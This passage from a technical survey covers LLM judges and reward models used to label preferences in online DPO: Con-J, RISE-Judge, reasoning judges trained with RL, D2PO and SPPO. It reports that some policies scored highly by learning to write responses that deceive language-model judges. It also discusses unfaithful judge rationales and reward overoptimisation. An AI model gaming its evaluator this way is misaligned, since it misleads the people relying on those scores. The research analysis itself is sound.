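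## Does a judge that writes out its reasons label better?

OAIF and Self-Judge take each label from a single token, which is quick but gives no reasons. A judge can instead write a comparison of the two responses and end with a verdict. This takes more computing time, so it is only worthwhile if the written reasons (the rationale) improve the labels. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a judge, Con-J, in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. Their later conference paper, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (2025), also reports the judge's accuracy when it gives no rationale.

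### How Con-J learns to judge

Con-J starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and a set of answer pairs with human labels. Each pair goes through four steps.

1. The model reads the question and both answers, then writes a rationale and the number of the better answer. It does this eight times, with enough randomness for the judgments to differ.
2. The human label sorts the judgments. Those with the right verdict count as correct, and those with the wrong verdict or none at all count as incorrect.
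3. If all eight judgments favour the same answer, there is nothing to contrast. Hint-driven sampling gets round this by telling the model which answer is better and asking for a rationale to match. A true hint and a false hint together yield one correct and one incorrect judgment. (The published algorithm does this for every pair, not only the one-sided ones.)
4. DPO trains the model to favour the correct judgments over the incorrect ones.

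DPO has a different job here from the one it has in the rest of online DPO. It trains the judge, and the two texts it compares are judgments, not answers to a user. The loss for one pair of judgments is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_J(j^+\mid p)}{\pi_{J,0}(j^+\mid p)}-\log\frac{\pi_J(j^-\mid p)}{\pi_{J,0}(j^-\mid p)}\right]\right)-\alpha\log\pi_J(j^+\mid p),$$

where $\pi_J$ is the judge, $\pi_{J,0}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $p$ contains the instructions, the question and both answers. The correct judgment is $j^+$, the incorrect one is $j^-$, and $\eta$ plays the part of $\beta$. The last term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct judgment, with a weight $\alpha$ of only one millionth. If Con-J then labelled pairs for online DPO, a separate DPO run would train the policy.

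Meta-Rewarding also trains a judge on pairs of evaluations, but it uses the model's own judgments to pick the better evaluation, whereas Con-J uses human labels.

### From eight judgments to a training example

One of the paper's example questions asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. Both answers divide the volume by the base area, but Answer 1 gets 6 and Answer 2 gets 5. The label favours Answer 1.

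Suppose five of the eight judgments choose Answer 1, two choose Answer 2, and one runs past the limit of 512 tokens before reaching a verdict. The first five are correct, and the other three count as incorrect. Matching each incorrect judgment with a different correct one gives three training pairs. In one pair, the correct judgment might point out the calculation error in Answer 2, while the incorrect one praises Answer 2 for being concise. DPO makes the correct judgment more probable relative to the incorrect one, given the same question and answers.

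If all eight judgments had chosen Answer 1, the model would be given the false hint that Answer 2 is better, so that it would write the missing argument for Answer 2.

A judgment counts as correct whenever its verdict matches the human label, even if it picks Answer 1 because that answer is longer. DPO then reinforces the whole text, including the bad reason. Without the rule that unfinished judgments count as incorrect, the judge wrote longer and longer rationales as training went on.

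### Accuracy with and without reasons

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J on three proprietary datasets of human-labelled pairs: about 120,000 for text creation (such as poems and headlines) and about 50,000 each for school mathematics and code. For comparison, they trained a conventional (scalar) reward model from the same starting model on the same data. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label on new pairs.

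| Judge | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, before training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Con-J, supervised term only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Con-J, no hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Con-J, no supervised term | 72.2% | 81.3% | 70.3% |
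| Con-J, no rationales | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |

Con-J's lead over the scalar model is three points in text creation. In mathematics and code it is less than a point and not statistically significant.

Fine-tuning on correct judgments alone hardly helped. Ye and colleagues explain that "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is correct for some pairs, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. A model that only imitates such sentences may learn their shared wording without learning to tell which answer has the errors. Contrasting correct judgments with incorrect ones provides that information, and the hints make this contrast available for every pair. Removing the supervised term lowered accuracy in mathematics by 3.7 points, a surprisingly large effect for a term with such a small weight.

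The last row shows that Con-J was as accurate without rationales as with them, with no significant differences. Its lead over the scalar model in text creation therefore comes from something else, perhaps from giving the verdict as text instead of through a new scoring layer. Ye and colleagues suggest that rationales added nothing because the answers often already contain reasoning. That is plausible for worked mathematics solutions but not for headlines and poems, where rationales didn't help either.

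### Deliberately biased training data

Rationales made a clearer difference when the training labels were misleading. Ye and colleagues filtered the mathematics data so that the preferred answer always had the correct solution, then had GPT-4o add a bias to a chosen share of the training pairs. For the format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer in plain language and the other in formal language. For the length bias, it added a restatement of the main points to the end of the preferred answer. The researchers then tested the judges on an unchanged test set and on one with the bias reversed, so that the wrong answer had the plain style or the extra text.

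Con-J did significantly better with rationales than without them on the reversed test set when more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than 33% had the length bias. On the unchanged test set, the two versions had similar average accuracy, but they differed greatly when the set was split by length. The next table shows this split for judges trained entirely on length-biased pairs.

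| Judge | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is no longer than the other |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 67.95% | 58.71% |
| Con-J, no rationales | 83.01% | 47.14% |

The version without rationales had largely learned to pick the longer answer, so its accuracy fell by 36 points when the longer answer wasn't the better one. With rationales, accuracy fell by 9 points. This matters for online DPO because the policy can learn a judge's bias toward longer answers, as it did with OSP.

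Con-J also resisted bias better than the scalar model, partly because of preferences already in the starting model. In one format-bias test, the starting model was right on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J beat the scalar model, but on only 49.8% of those where Con-J lost to it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this influence could be a drawback when the labels are sound but differ from the starting model's preferences.

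### Is there a proof that rationales resist bias?

Ye and colleagues give a theoretical argument as well. If a judgment consists of a rationale $j_r$ and a verdict $j_y$, the probability of the verdict is

$$P(j_y\mid p)=\sum_{j_r}P(j_y\mid j_r,p)\,P(j_r\mid p),$$

and training on whole judgments minimises $-\log P(j_y\mid j_r,p)-\log P(j_r\mid p)$. They argue that the bias in the labels then spreads over both terms, so less of it reaches the verdict, and that having to predict the rationale as well discourages the judge from relying on shortcuts.

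The equation is correct, but it holds for any text that comes before a verdict and has no term for bias. The conclusion would follow only if the rationales were less biased than the labels. Con-J's training doesn't guarantee that, because it uses the same biased labels to select the rationales. If the label always favours the longer answer, a judgment that praises the longer answer for its thoroughness counts as correct. The argument also concerns the supervised loss, whereas Con-J relies almost entirely on DPO.

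Con-J also keeps the pretrained model's structure, while the scalar model adds a scoring layer with random initial weights. If the pretrained weights are already close to those of an ideal judge, training that stays near them should pick up less bias. This might explain why Con-J resists bias better than the scalar model, but it can't explain why rationales help, since the version without them has no new layer either.

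Ye and colleagues rightly call all this a theoretical motivation, so the case for rationales rests on the experiment, which covers two artificial biases in one subject.

### Are the reasons correct?

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the judge's rationales in mathematics from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict. As the judge trained on more pairs, correctness rose but consistency fell. Correctness rose even though the labels covered only the verdicts, presumably because sound reasons lead to right verdicts more often than unsound ones do, so selecting for right verdicts also favours sound reasons.

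Six graduate students then rated judgments on 100 pairs without using GPT-4o and found the same pattern. Average correctness was 3.47 for Con-J and 2.95 for the untrained model, while average consistency was 2.87 for Con-J and 2.91 for the untrained model.

In one example from the paper, soldiers are building a 2,000-metre line and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. They have 950 metres left, so they need to build 475 a day over the last two days. Answer 1 gets the subtraction wrong and arrives at 700. Con-J chose the correct Answer 2, but its rationale described Answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the error.

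Such mismatches suggest that the verdict may be wrong. Con-J's verdicts were right 85.0% of the time overall, but 59.9% of the time when GPT-4o gave the rationale one of the two lower consistency ratings. An online labeller could drop those pairs, but a second model would have to read every rationale to find them.

Better rationales in the training data may also improve the verdicts. In a small test, Ye and colleagues trained one judge on 3,181 examples with highly rated rationales and another on the same number of examples with lower-rated rationales. The first judge was 67.59% accurate and the second 64.27%. The filtering might also have selected easier pairs, which could account for some of the gap.

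### Do better verdicts make a better policy?

Ye and colleagues mention online DPO as a reason for building Con-J, but they never trained a policy on its labels. They measured Con-J's agreement with people on fixed pairs, which does not directly show how well it would label for a policy that keeps changing.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, did take this further step with their 32-billion-parameter judge, RISE-Judge. They trained it in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o wrote step-by-step judgments of labelled pairs, with the answers in both orders, and RISE-Judge learned to imitate about 20,000 examples in which GPT-4o had been right both times. The second stage used the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong or judged inconsistently. RISE-Judge wrote several judgments of each pair and was then trained with DPO to prefer the correct ones to the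 incorrect ones, much as in Con-J.

Training with the imitation stage alone gave a RewardBench score of 87.7%, barely above the 87.0% of an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B assistant. Adding the stage that contrasts right and wrong judgments raised the score to 92.7%, so most of the improvement came from that stage, as with Con-J. In the same comparison, the public version of Con-J scored 87.1%, and a 70-billion-parameter judge scored 90.0%. The larger judge came from Self-Taught Evaluators, a method that generates its own training comparisons instead of collecting human labels. These judges differ in size and training data, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

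To test the labels, Yu and colleagues had an in-house policy write 16 responses to each prompt. RISE-Judge compared the responses in a knockout tournament to find the two best and the two worst, and the researchers then trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. The table shows scores out of 10 on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark graded here by GPT-4o.

| Source of labels | Overall | Language | Reasoning |
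|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE-Judge | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

The paper describes its results as consisting of a language part and a reasoning part, on which RISE-Judge's labels had an advantage over GPT-4o's of 0.02 and 0.11 points. The overall scores suggest a much larger advantage, with twice the improvement, but in every row the overall score is lower than both parts, so it can't be an average of them. The experiment supports the claim that a trained judge can replace GPT-4o as a labeller. It doesn't show that rationales help, because it includes neither a scalar reward model nor a judge that gives verdicts without reasons.

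### Judges that learn to reason by reinforcement learning

J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, all from 2025, train the judge with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The judge reasons at length before its verdict and earns a reward when the verdict matches a known label. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, write that these judges do better on fixed benchmarks, but that this work had not systematically tested what happens when a policy trains on their scores.

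They ran that test with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, standing in for the human. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score straight away. The reasoning judges first imitated the large model's reasoning and scores, then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. For a true score $s$ and a valid predicted score $\hat s$, the reward was

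$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

so predicting 5 when the true score is 7 earned about 0.95. An output with no valid score earned −1.

Before this training, reasoning usually made the Qwen3 models agree more closely with the large model. Afterwards, the gap between judges that reasoned and those that didn't was much smaller. The reinforcement-learning stage mainly taught the reasoning judges to finish properly, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

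The two kinds of judge nevertheless produced very different policies. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges received rising scores from their own judge, while their scores from the large model began to fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges also received high scores from the large model, and by that measure a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced a better policy than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion. Longer reasoning helped further. Agreement on a fixed set of pairs, the measure Ye and colleagues relied on, therefore did not reveal a difference that mattered greatly in training.

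This result is limited evidence about online DPO for three reasons. The successful policies scored highly by learning to write responses that deceive language-model judges, so their scores don't show that their answers were better. The policies trained with GRPO on numerical scores, not with DPO on pairs, although reasoning judges also had an advantage when they compared responses two at a time. Finally, judges that reasoned but skipped the imitation stage did not have the same success, because they needed access to the large model's reasoning, which human labels don't provide.

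### What the reasoning costs

In Liu and colleagues' main setup, the policy trained on 32 A100 GPUs and the reasoning judge ran on another 32. A full run took about 120 hours, or roughly 3,840 GPU-hours each for the policy and the judge. Using a reasoning judge therefore doubled the hardware compared with training the policy alone, and training the judge took more compute on top of that.

A rough calculation shows why the cost is so high. The 2,000-step run in the first section needs 256,000 labels, or 512,000 verdicts if the judge sees each pair in both orders. At one token per verdict, the judge generates about half a million tokens. With a modest rationale of 100 tokens, it generates about 52 million. (The judge also has to read both responses each time, a cost that is the same in either case.)

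Limiting the length of the reasoning saves money but can leave some comparisons without a label. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge for Indian languages whose score on the benchmark JudgeBench fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens, because the limit cut off some judgments before the verdict. It advises developers to measure how often a judge finishes within the limit they will use in training. It also reports side effects in the policy trained against this judge. When the target language was English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the source text instead. The judge had learned from model-generated labels, and nobody had checked it against the preferences of people who speak the languages.

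Two methods save computing time by having the judge reason only about difficult pairs. *CAMEL* (2026) has the judge give a verdict immediately and reconsider only if the comparison is unclear. It does not train the initial verdict, and its reward depends only on whether the final verdict is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) instead trains the immediate verdict with the Bradley-Terry loss, then uses GRPO to train the longer reasoning that follows when confidence is low.

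If one pair in five needs 400 tokens of reasoning and the rest need one token, the judge generates an average of about 81 tokens per pair, a fifth of what it would generate by reasoning about every pair. Like OSP's soft labels, both methods depend on the judge having low confidence in its wrong labels.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

Con-J writes its rationale before its verdict, so the verdict can depend on the rationale. But the model may already favour one answer when it starts writing, and the rationale then only justifies a choice it didn't cause. Hint-driven sampling produces such rationales by giving the model the verdict and having it write a justification. Adding these judgments to the training data raised accuracy by 11 points in text creation and 8 in mathematics, so a good part of Con-J's accuracy comes from rationales that could not have caused their verdicts.

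In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges' rationales follow the evidence. Their judges compared two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences from the source. The texts stayed the same, but the judges saw them with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, a credible but meaningless badge, or swapped labels that the researchers later corrected. A judge that relies on the texts should give the same verdict and much the same rationale every time.

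On a dataset of 1,000 summaries, the rationales shifted substantially towards the labels and badges. The researchers also measured this shift in cases where the verdict hadn't changed, because a judge that gives different reasons for the same choice between the same texts is probably not reporting what determined its choice.

In online DPO, wordiness and a confident tone are a more relevant danger than misleading source labels. The judge isn't shown where a response came from, and both responses usually come from the same policy, but that policy can learn to be wordy and sound confident. Tapwal and colleagues found that these traits shifted both verdicts and rationales, even for identical summaries.

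Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, splits the judgment into stages. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and cannot edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. Judges using this method were much less sensitive to irrelevant cues than the baselines were. However, a judge could still slant the notes, and several rounds of writing per pair would take a lot of compute in online training.

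Researchers disagree about how to tell whether reasoning is faithful. A common test gives a model a hint and checks whether its reasoning mentions using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also shows that the test's reliability depends on which model checks the reasoning. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the cases that gpt-oss-20b flagged as acknowledging a hint, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

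*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model rewarded for correct answers may still write reasoning that can't be verified or that doesn't affect its answer. The reasoning judges in the previous sections are trained in a similar way. In one of the paper's tests, a separate model predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained judge, and its accuracy rose. This shows that the rationales contain information about the right verdict, but it doesn't show that Con-J based its own verdict on them.

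A correct label trains the policy equally well whether or not the judge's rationale is faithful. Faithfulness matters when people read the rationales to find bad labels, because a convincing but invented reason can hide the cue that decided the verdict.

### Giving the reasons to the policy

The labelling methods above discard the rationale once they have the verdict. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, instead train the policy on it. They take an existing preference dataset, have a language model explain why the chosen response is better, and add the explanation $r$ to the DPO loss:

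$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,y_w\succ y_l).$$

The policy learns both to favour the chosen response and to explain the preference, with $\gamma$ setting the weight of the explanation. An ordinary label shows which response is better, but not whether its accuracy, tone or length made it better. In a theoretical analysis, Just and colleagues find that a rationale adds the most information when it predicts the preference well and the responses alone would suggest a biased answer. Ye and colleagues saw something similar with length bias.

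Training with rationales took as little as a third of the data that ordinary DPO needed. With the same amount of data, the policy's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model rose by 8–9%. Models with no more than 8 billion parameters could write useful rationales. The rationales come after the label, so they only have to explain well why it is right, not how it was chosen. These experiments used fixed datasets, but an online run with a judge like Con-J would already have a rationale for every new pair.

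## When does a trained reward model help, and must it be kept up to date?

Unlike a prompted judge, a reward model has to learn from labelled pairs before it can label new ones. But it scores a response in a single pass without writing any text, which makes it practical to run on every new response. The simplest methods train the reward model once and leave it unchanged. Others keep collecting trusted labels and training it as the policy changes.

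### A fixed reward model as labeller

In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of DPO with a fixed reward model. They started from a Llama 7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses.

1. They trained it with DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for methods of this kind.
2. The trained model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts.
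3. AlpacaFarm's own reward model scored the responses, and the highest and lowest scores formed a pair.
4. They went back to the fine-tuned model and trained it on the old and new pairs together.

The new pairs raised the win rate against text-davinci-003 from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three runs. PPO reached 48.5%.

The main purpose of the work was to test a different loss. Unlike DPO, the Pairwise Cringe loss influences where the rejected response's probability goes. It contrasts each token of the rejected response with an alternative sampled from the policy's five most probable other tokens, so the probability tends to move to words the policy already finds plausible. It also raises the probability of the chosen response directly. It multiplies both effects by

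$$g=\sigma\left(\frac{b-M}{\tau}\right),$$

where $M$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $b$ and $\tau$ are settings. As the chosen response becomes much more probable than the rejected one, $g$ approaches zero and the pair stops affecting the policy. With this loss, the new pairs raised the win rate from 52.0% to 54.7%, so their benefit didn't depend on DPO.

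A reward model's labels can help even though its only information about human preferences comes from the pairs it was trained on. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *RLHF Workflow* that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy, which may explain why. Their conjecture resembles Guo and colleagues' argument that choosing between responses is easier than writing them. Xu and colleagues' result is consistent with this, although their second run also had more data.

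### What training adds to a judge

Dong and colleagues compared a prompted judge with two trained ones, all built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One trained model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, gives each response a score. The other reads two responses and gives the probability that the first is better, as Self-Judge does. The table shows their accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench.

| Labeller | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
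|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no special training | 93.6% | 44.3% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Trained to score | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Trained to compare | 98.3% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 94.7% |

Training made little difference on easy conversations, where the prompted model was already accurate, and a large difference everywhere else. On hard chat, the prompted model did worse than chance. A reward model therefore seems most useful when the available judge is small and developers have a broad set of labelled pairs. In OAIF, by contrast, the reward model had learned only to imitate the much stronger judge it was compared with.

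Dong and colleagues chose to label preferences with the model that scores responses individually. Ranking eight responses this way takes eight scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons. A length penalty is also easy to subtract from a score.

Training consisted of three rounds of iterative DPO, with 20,000 prompts per round. The policy wrote several responses to each prompt (the description gives 8 in one place and 16 in another), and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The policy was then trained on all the pairs collected so far, always with the original fine-tuned model as the reference. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on Arena-Hard.

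| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 10.2% | 5.6 | not reported |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4 | not reported |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B as labeller | 20.7% | 24.3 | 745 |
| Iterative DPO, own reward model | 31.3% | 29.1 | 656 |
| Iterative DPO, own reward model with length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1 | 382 |

Training on fresh responses labelled by a good fixed reward model clearly beats offline DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO. But with UltraRM-13B, an older and larger reward model, iterative DPO lost its advantage on AlpacaEval. UltraRM's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with response length, compared with 0.06 for the newer reward model, and the policy trained with UltraRM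 wrote longer answers.

The run with UltraRM also had a lower training loss. Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM's labels were more consistent and therefore easier to learn. A falling DPO loss shows that the policy is learning to match the labels, so it is no evidence that the labels are good.

The length penalty was 0.001 points per character, so an extra thousand characters lowered a response's reward by one point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that reduces its chance of beating an otherwise equal response from 50% to 27%. The policy's responses became much shorter and its AlpacaEval result rose, but its Arena-Hard score fell. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's scoring is biased towards long answers, since it didn't adjust for length.

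Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.2% after fine-tuning to 80.7%, and the other academic benchmarks showed no large losses. These results depended on when training stopped. Other settings raised the AlpacaEval figure to 44.8%, but the academic scores then fell significantly. Dong and colleagues chose their final model by having people check some of its answers.

### A fixed model that compares responses

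A scoring model can't represent circular preferences. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by labelling with PairRM, a small model that compares two responses at a time. The paper's method, SPPO, aims for a Nash equilibrium, as DNO does.

SPPO starts from an update that provably approaches this equilibrium. If $P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a response sampled from the current policy $\pi_t$, the next policy is

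$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)},$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Taking logarithms shows how much each response's log-probability should change, but the answer includes the intractable term $\log Z_t(x)$. DPO cancels that term, whereas SPPO approximates it with the constant $\eta/2$, which gives every response its own target:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\approx\eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

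Under SPPO, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons should gain $0.2\eta$ in log-probability, and one that wins half should keep the same log-probability. DPO could widen the gap between two responses by making both less probable, which SPPO discourages by giving each response its own target.

Using 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, SPPO reached length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 28.53% with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 38.77% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each more than 11 points above its starting model. The labeller, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters, which shows that a labeller can be far smaller than the policy. The training run did not use GPT-4, though PairRM had itself been trained on a large set of labelled pairs.

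Wu and colleagues also report that models trained with iterative DPO and IPO tend to get worse on other benchmarks as they optimise for PairRM's preferences, while SPPO's gains are more consistent. If so, the damage from a fixed labeller depends partly on the loss function. The decline under DPO and IPO fits Kim and colleagues' explanation of why PairRM fell behind SPA.

### How D2PO keeps the reward model up to date

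In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) keep training the reward model during the run. They combine a few gold labels from a trusted but costly source with many silver labels from the reward model, which they call a discriminator because it distinguishes better responses from worse ones.

Before the loop begins, the discriminator is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the policy with DPO, both on the same set of about 1,600 gold-labelled pairs. The loop then runs as follows.

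1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the pair joins a pool of candidates.
2. The discriminator scores both responses. The one with the higher score becomes the chosen response, which gives the pair a silver label.
3. DPO updates the policy on this pair. Steps 1 to 3 repeat for a set number of pairs.
4. D2PO takes from the pool the few pairs whose two scores are closest together and gets gold labels for them.
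5. The gold labels update the discriminator, again with the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. The same gold labels update the policy with DPO.
7. D2PO empties the pool and returns to step 1 with the updated discriminator.

Suppose one pair in the pool has scores of 1.2 and 0.9, and another has scores of 3.0 and 0.5. The discriminator gives its preferred response a 57% chance of being better in the first pair and 92% in the second, so the first pair is more likely to go to the gold labeller. However, picking pairs at random generally worked about as well as this method.

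Silver labels train only the policy. If they also trained the discriminator, it would be learning from its own guesses, including the wrong ones.

Most of the experiments used artificial tasks with a formula as the gold labeller, so the researchers could measure exactly how good each response was. Unique Nouns rewards the number of different nouns in a 50-token response. Word Collector gives one point for each of 30 common words that appear in a response. Contrastive Distillation rewards text that has a high probability under a larger language model and a low probability under a smaller one. In the mathematics task, the model works out an expression step by step and loses points for every character that differs from the correct working.

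| Task | Gold labels during the run | Silver labels | Silver labels per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16 |
| Word Collector | 4,000 | 64,000 | 16 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 2,000 | 64,000 | 32 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 32,000 | 16 |

In Word Collector, for example, the policy trains on 32 silver-labelled pairs, then two pairs get gold labels. Including the 1,600 initial labels lowers the ratios to about 6, 11, 18 and 9 silver labels for each gold one.

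In one of the chat experiments, GPT-4 supplied 500 gold labels for about $60, or 12 cents each. Judging by its settings, the run used about 6,400 silver-labelled pairs. Labelling those with GPT-4 at the same price would have cost about $770.

### Does a fixed reward model help if gold labels are plentiful?

Before testing D2PO, Singhal and colleagues gave three simpler methods the same 50,000 gold-labelled pairs. Offline DPO trained on them directly. The other two used them to train a fixed reward model, which then scored fresh responses for PPO or labelled them for online DPO. The table shows the final gold reward. The tasks use different scales, but higher is always better.

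| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO with fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO with a fixed reward model beat offline DPO and PPO on every task. The gold labels behind all three methods came from the same source, so better labels can't explain the gain. This makes the comparison cleaner than OAIF's comparison with offline DPO. PPO also trained on fresh responses but did worse than offline DPO on two tasks, so fresh responses alone were not enough to beat offline DPO consistently.

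### How a fixed reward model goes out of date

Although the fixed reward model came out ahead, its labels became much less accurate during training. Singhal and colleagues repeatedly sampled pairs from the current policy and checked how often the reward model agreed with the gold reward, leaving out ties. Accuracy generally fell as training went on, most of all on Word Collector and mathematics. At some points it was about 50%, which is chance level, even though the reward model had been trained on 50,000 pairs.

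One Word Collector response, which had a reward of 18, suggests why. It contains the phrase "to ensure the best possible experience to generate the best possible data". The reward model was trained on the original pairs from ordinary chat data, in which few responses are packed with the target words, but it was now used to compare strings of stock phrases by how many of those words they contained.

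A second cause is overoptimisation. The policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model that scores most text accurately can therefore be wrong about much of what the policy writes.

The updated discriminator in D2PO did not decline in this way. Its accuracy stayed above chance and improved on some tasks, although it was trained on no more than 5,600 gold labels in total. Its advantage over a fixed model was smaller in a chat experiment where the gold labels came from Eurus, a strong reward model at the time.

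### What do the silver labels add?

Keeping the discriminator up to date requires gold labels, which developers could instead use to train the policy directly. Singhal and colleagues tested this alternative by running online DPO with gold labels only. On Word Collector, D2PO, which adds silver labels, needed 100 gold labels to match what the gold-only method achieved with 300. Including the 1,600 initial labels, the totals were about 1,700 and 1,900. D2PO therefore saved about two-thirds of the gold labels collected during the run, but only about a tenth of the total.

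D2PO also reached a higher reward on Contrastive Distillation and approached the best result on Unique Nouns sooner. It had no clear advantage on mathematics. Both online methods did much better than offline DPO or a fixed reward model given the same total number of gold labels.

D2PO gives the policy many more updates than gold-only training does, which could explain its advantage. To test this, the researchers reused each gold label for several updates on Word Collector. With 4,000 gold labels, the final reward was 12.1 with one update per label and 16.2 with four, but only 2.1 with sixteen, which gives the policy about as many updates as D2PO. Too many updates on the same pairs did harm, while D2PO remained stable over as many updates on new pairs. Mixing in older gold labels didn't help.

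### Which model should give the silver labels?

D2PO works with any labeller that can rank two responses, so Singhal and colleagues tried three. The first was the usual reward model. The second was a separate copy of the starting policy, trained with DPO on gold labels only, which labelled pairs with its implicit reward. The third was the policy itself, which labelled its own responses with its implicit reward, so it needed no separate discriminator.

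The two separate discriminators did about equally well. Self-labelling failed to converge on Unique Nouns and mathematics and did poorly on Word Collector. Singhal and colleagues think the main reason is that the policy trains on silver labels, so its mistakes as a labeller feed back into its later labels. SPA and DICE face the same circularity.

On Contrastive Distillation, however, self-labelling gave the best result of the three. The gold reward for this task is the difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same text. DPO's implicit reward has the same form, so the policy may have been well suited to the task.

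A further test suggests that reward models adapt faster than implicit rewards. The researchers took pairs from the first part of a D2PO run, trained each kind of discriminator on 5 or 50 of them, and measured its accuracy on other pairs from the same stage. After five examples, the reward model's accuracy rose from 60% to 61% on Word Collector, from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation, and from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns. The DPO discriminator's accuracy didn't change after five examples, and after 50 it rose by half a percentage point on one task. Each test set had only 250 pairs, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The discriminator was also unreliable early in training, when it was right only about 60% of the time.

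### Results on chat

Most of the artificial tasks used a policy with 125 million parameters, and the mathematics task used one with 1.3 billion, both tiny by current standards. The chat experiments used Llama-2-7B, with either 500 gold labels from GPT-4 or 3,000 from Eurus. In both settings, D2PO increased the gold reward more than the other methods did.

That improvement did not carry over reliably to AlpacaEval 2.0. With labels from GPT-4, D2PO's length-adjusted win rate was 8.26%, compared with 6.37% for online DPO without the updated discriminator. With labels from Eurus, the simpler method did better, at 10.43% compared with 6.34% for D2PO. Singhal and colleagues attribute the lack of a pattern to differences between what Eurus and similar labellers reward and what AlpacaEval measures. An updated discriminator can only bring the policy closer to the gold labeller's preferences, so training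 more efficiently may not help users if those preferences are a poor guide to quality.

### Retraining over several rounds

Later evidence on updating reward models comes mostly from reinforcement learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, study whether retraining the reward model stops overoptimisation or only delays it. They trained the policy with PPO, but as in online DPO, the reward model has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing.

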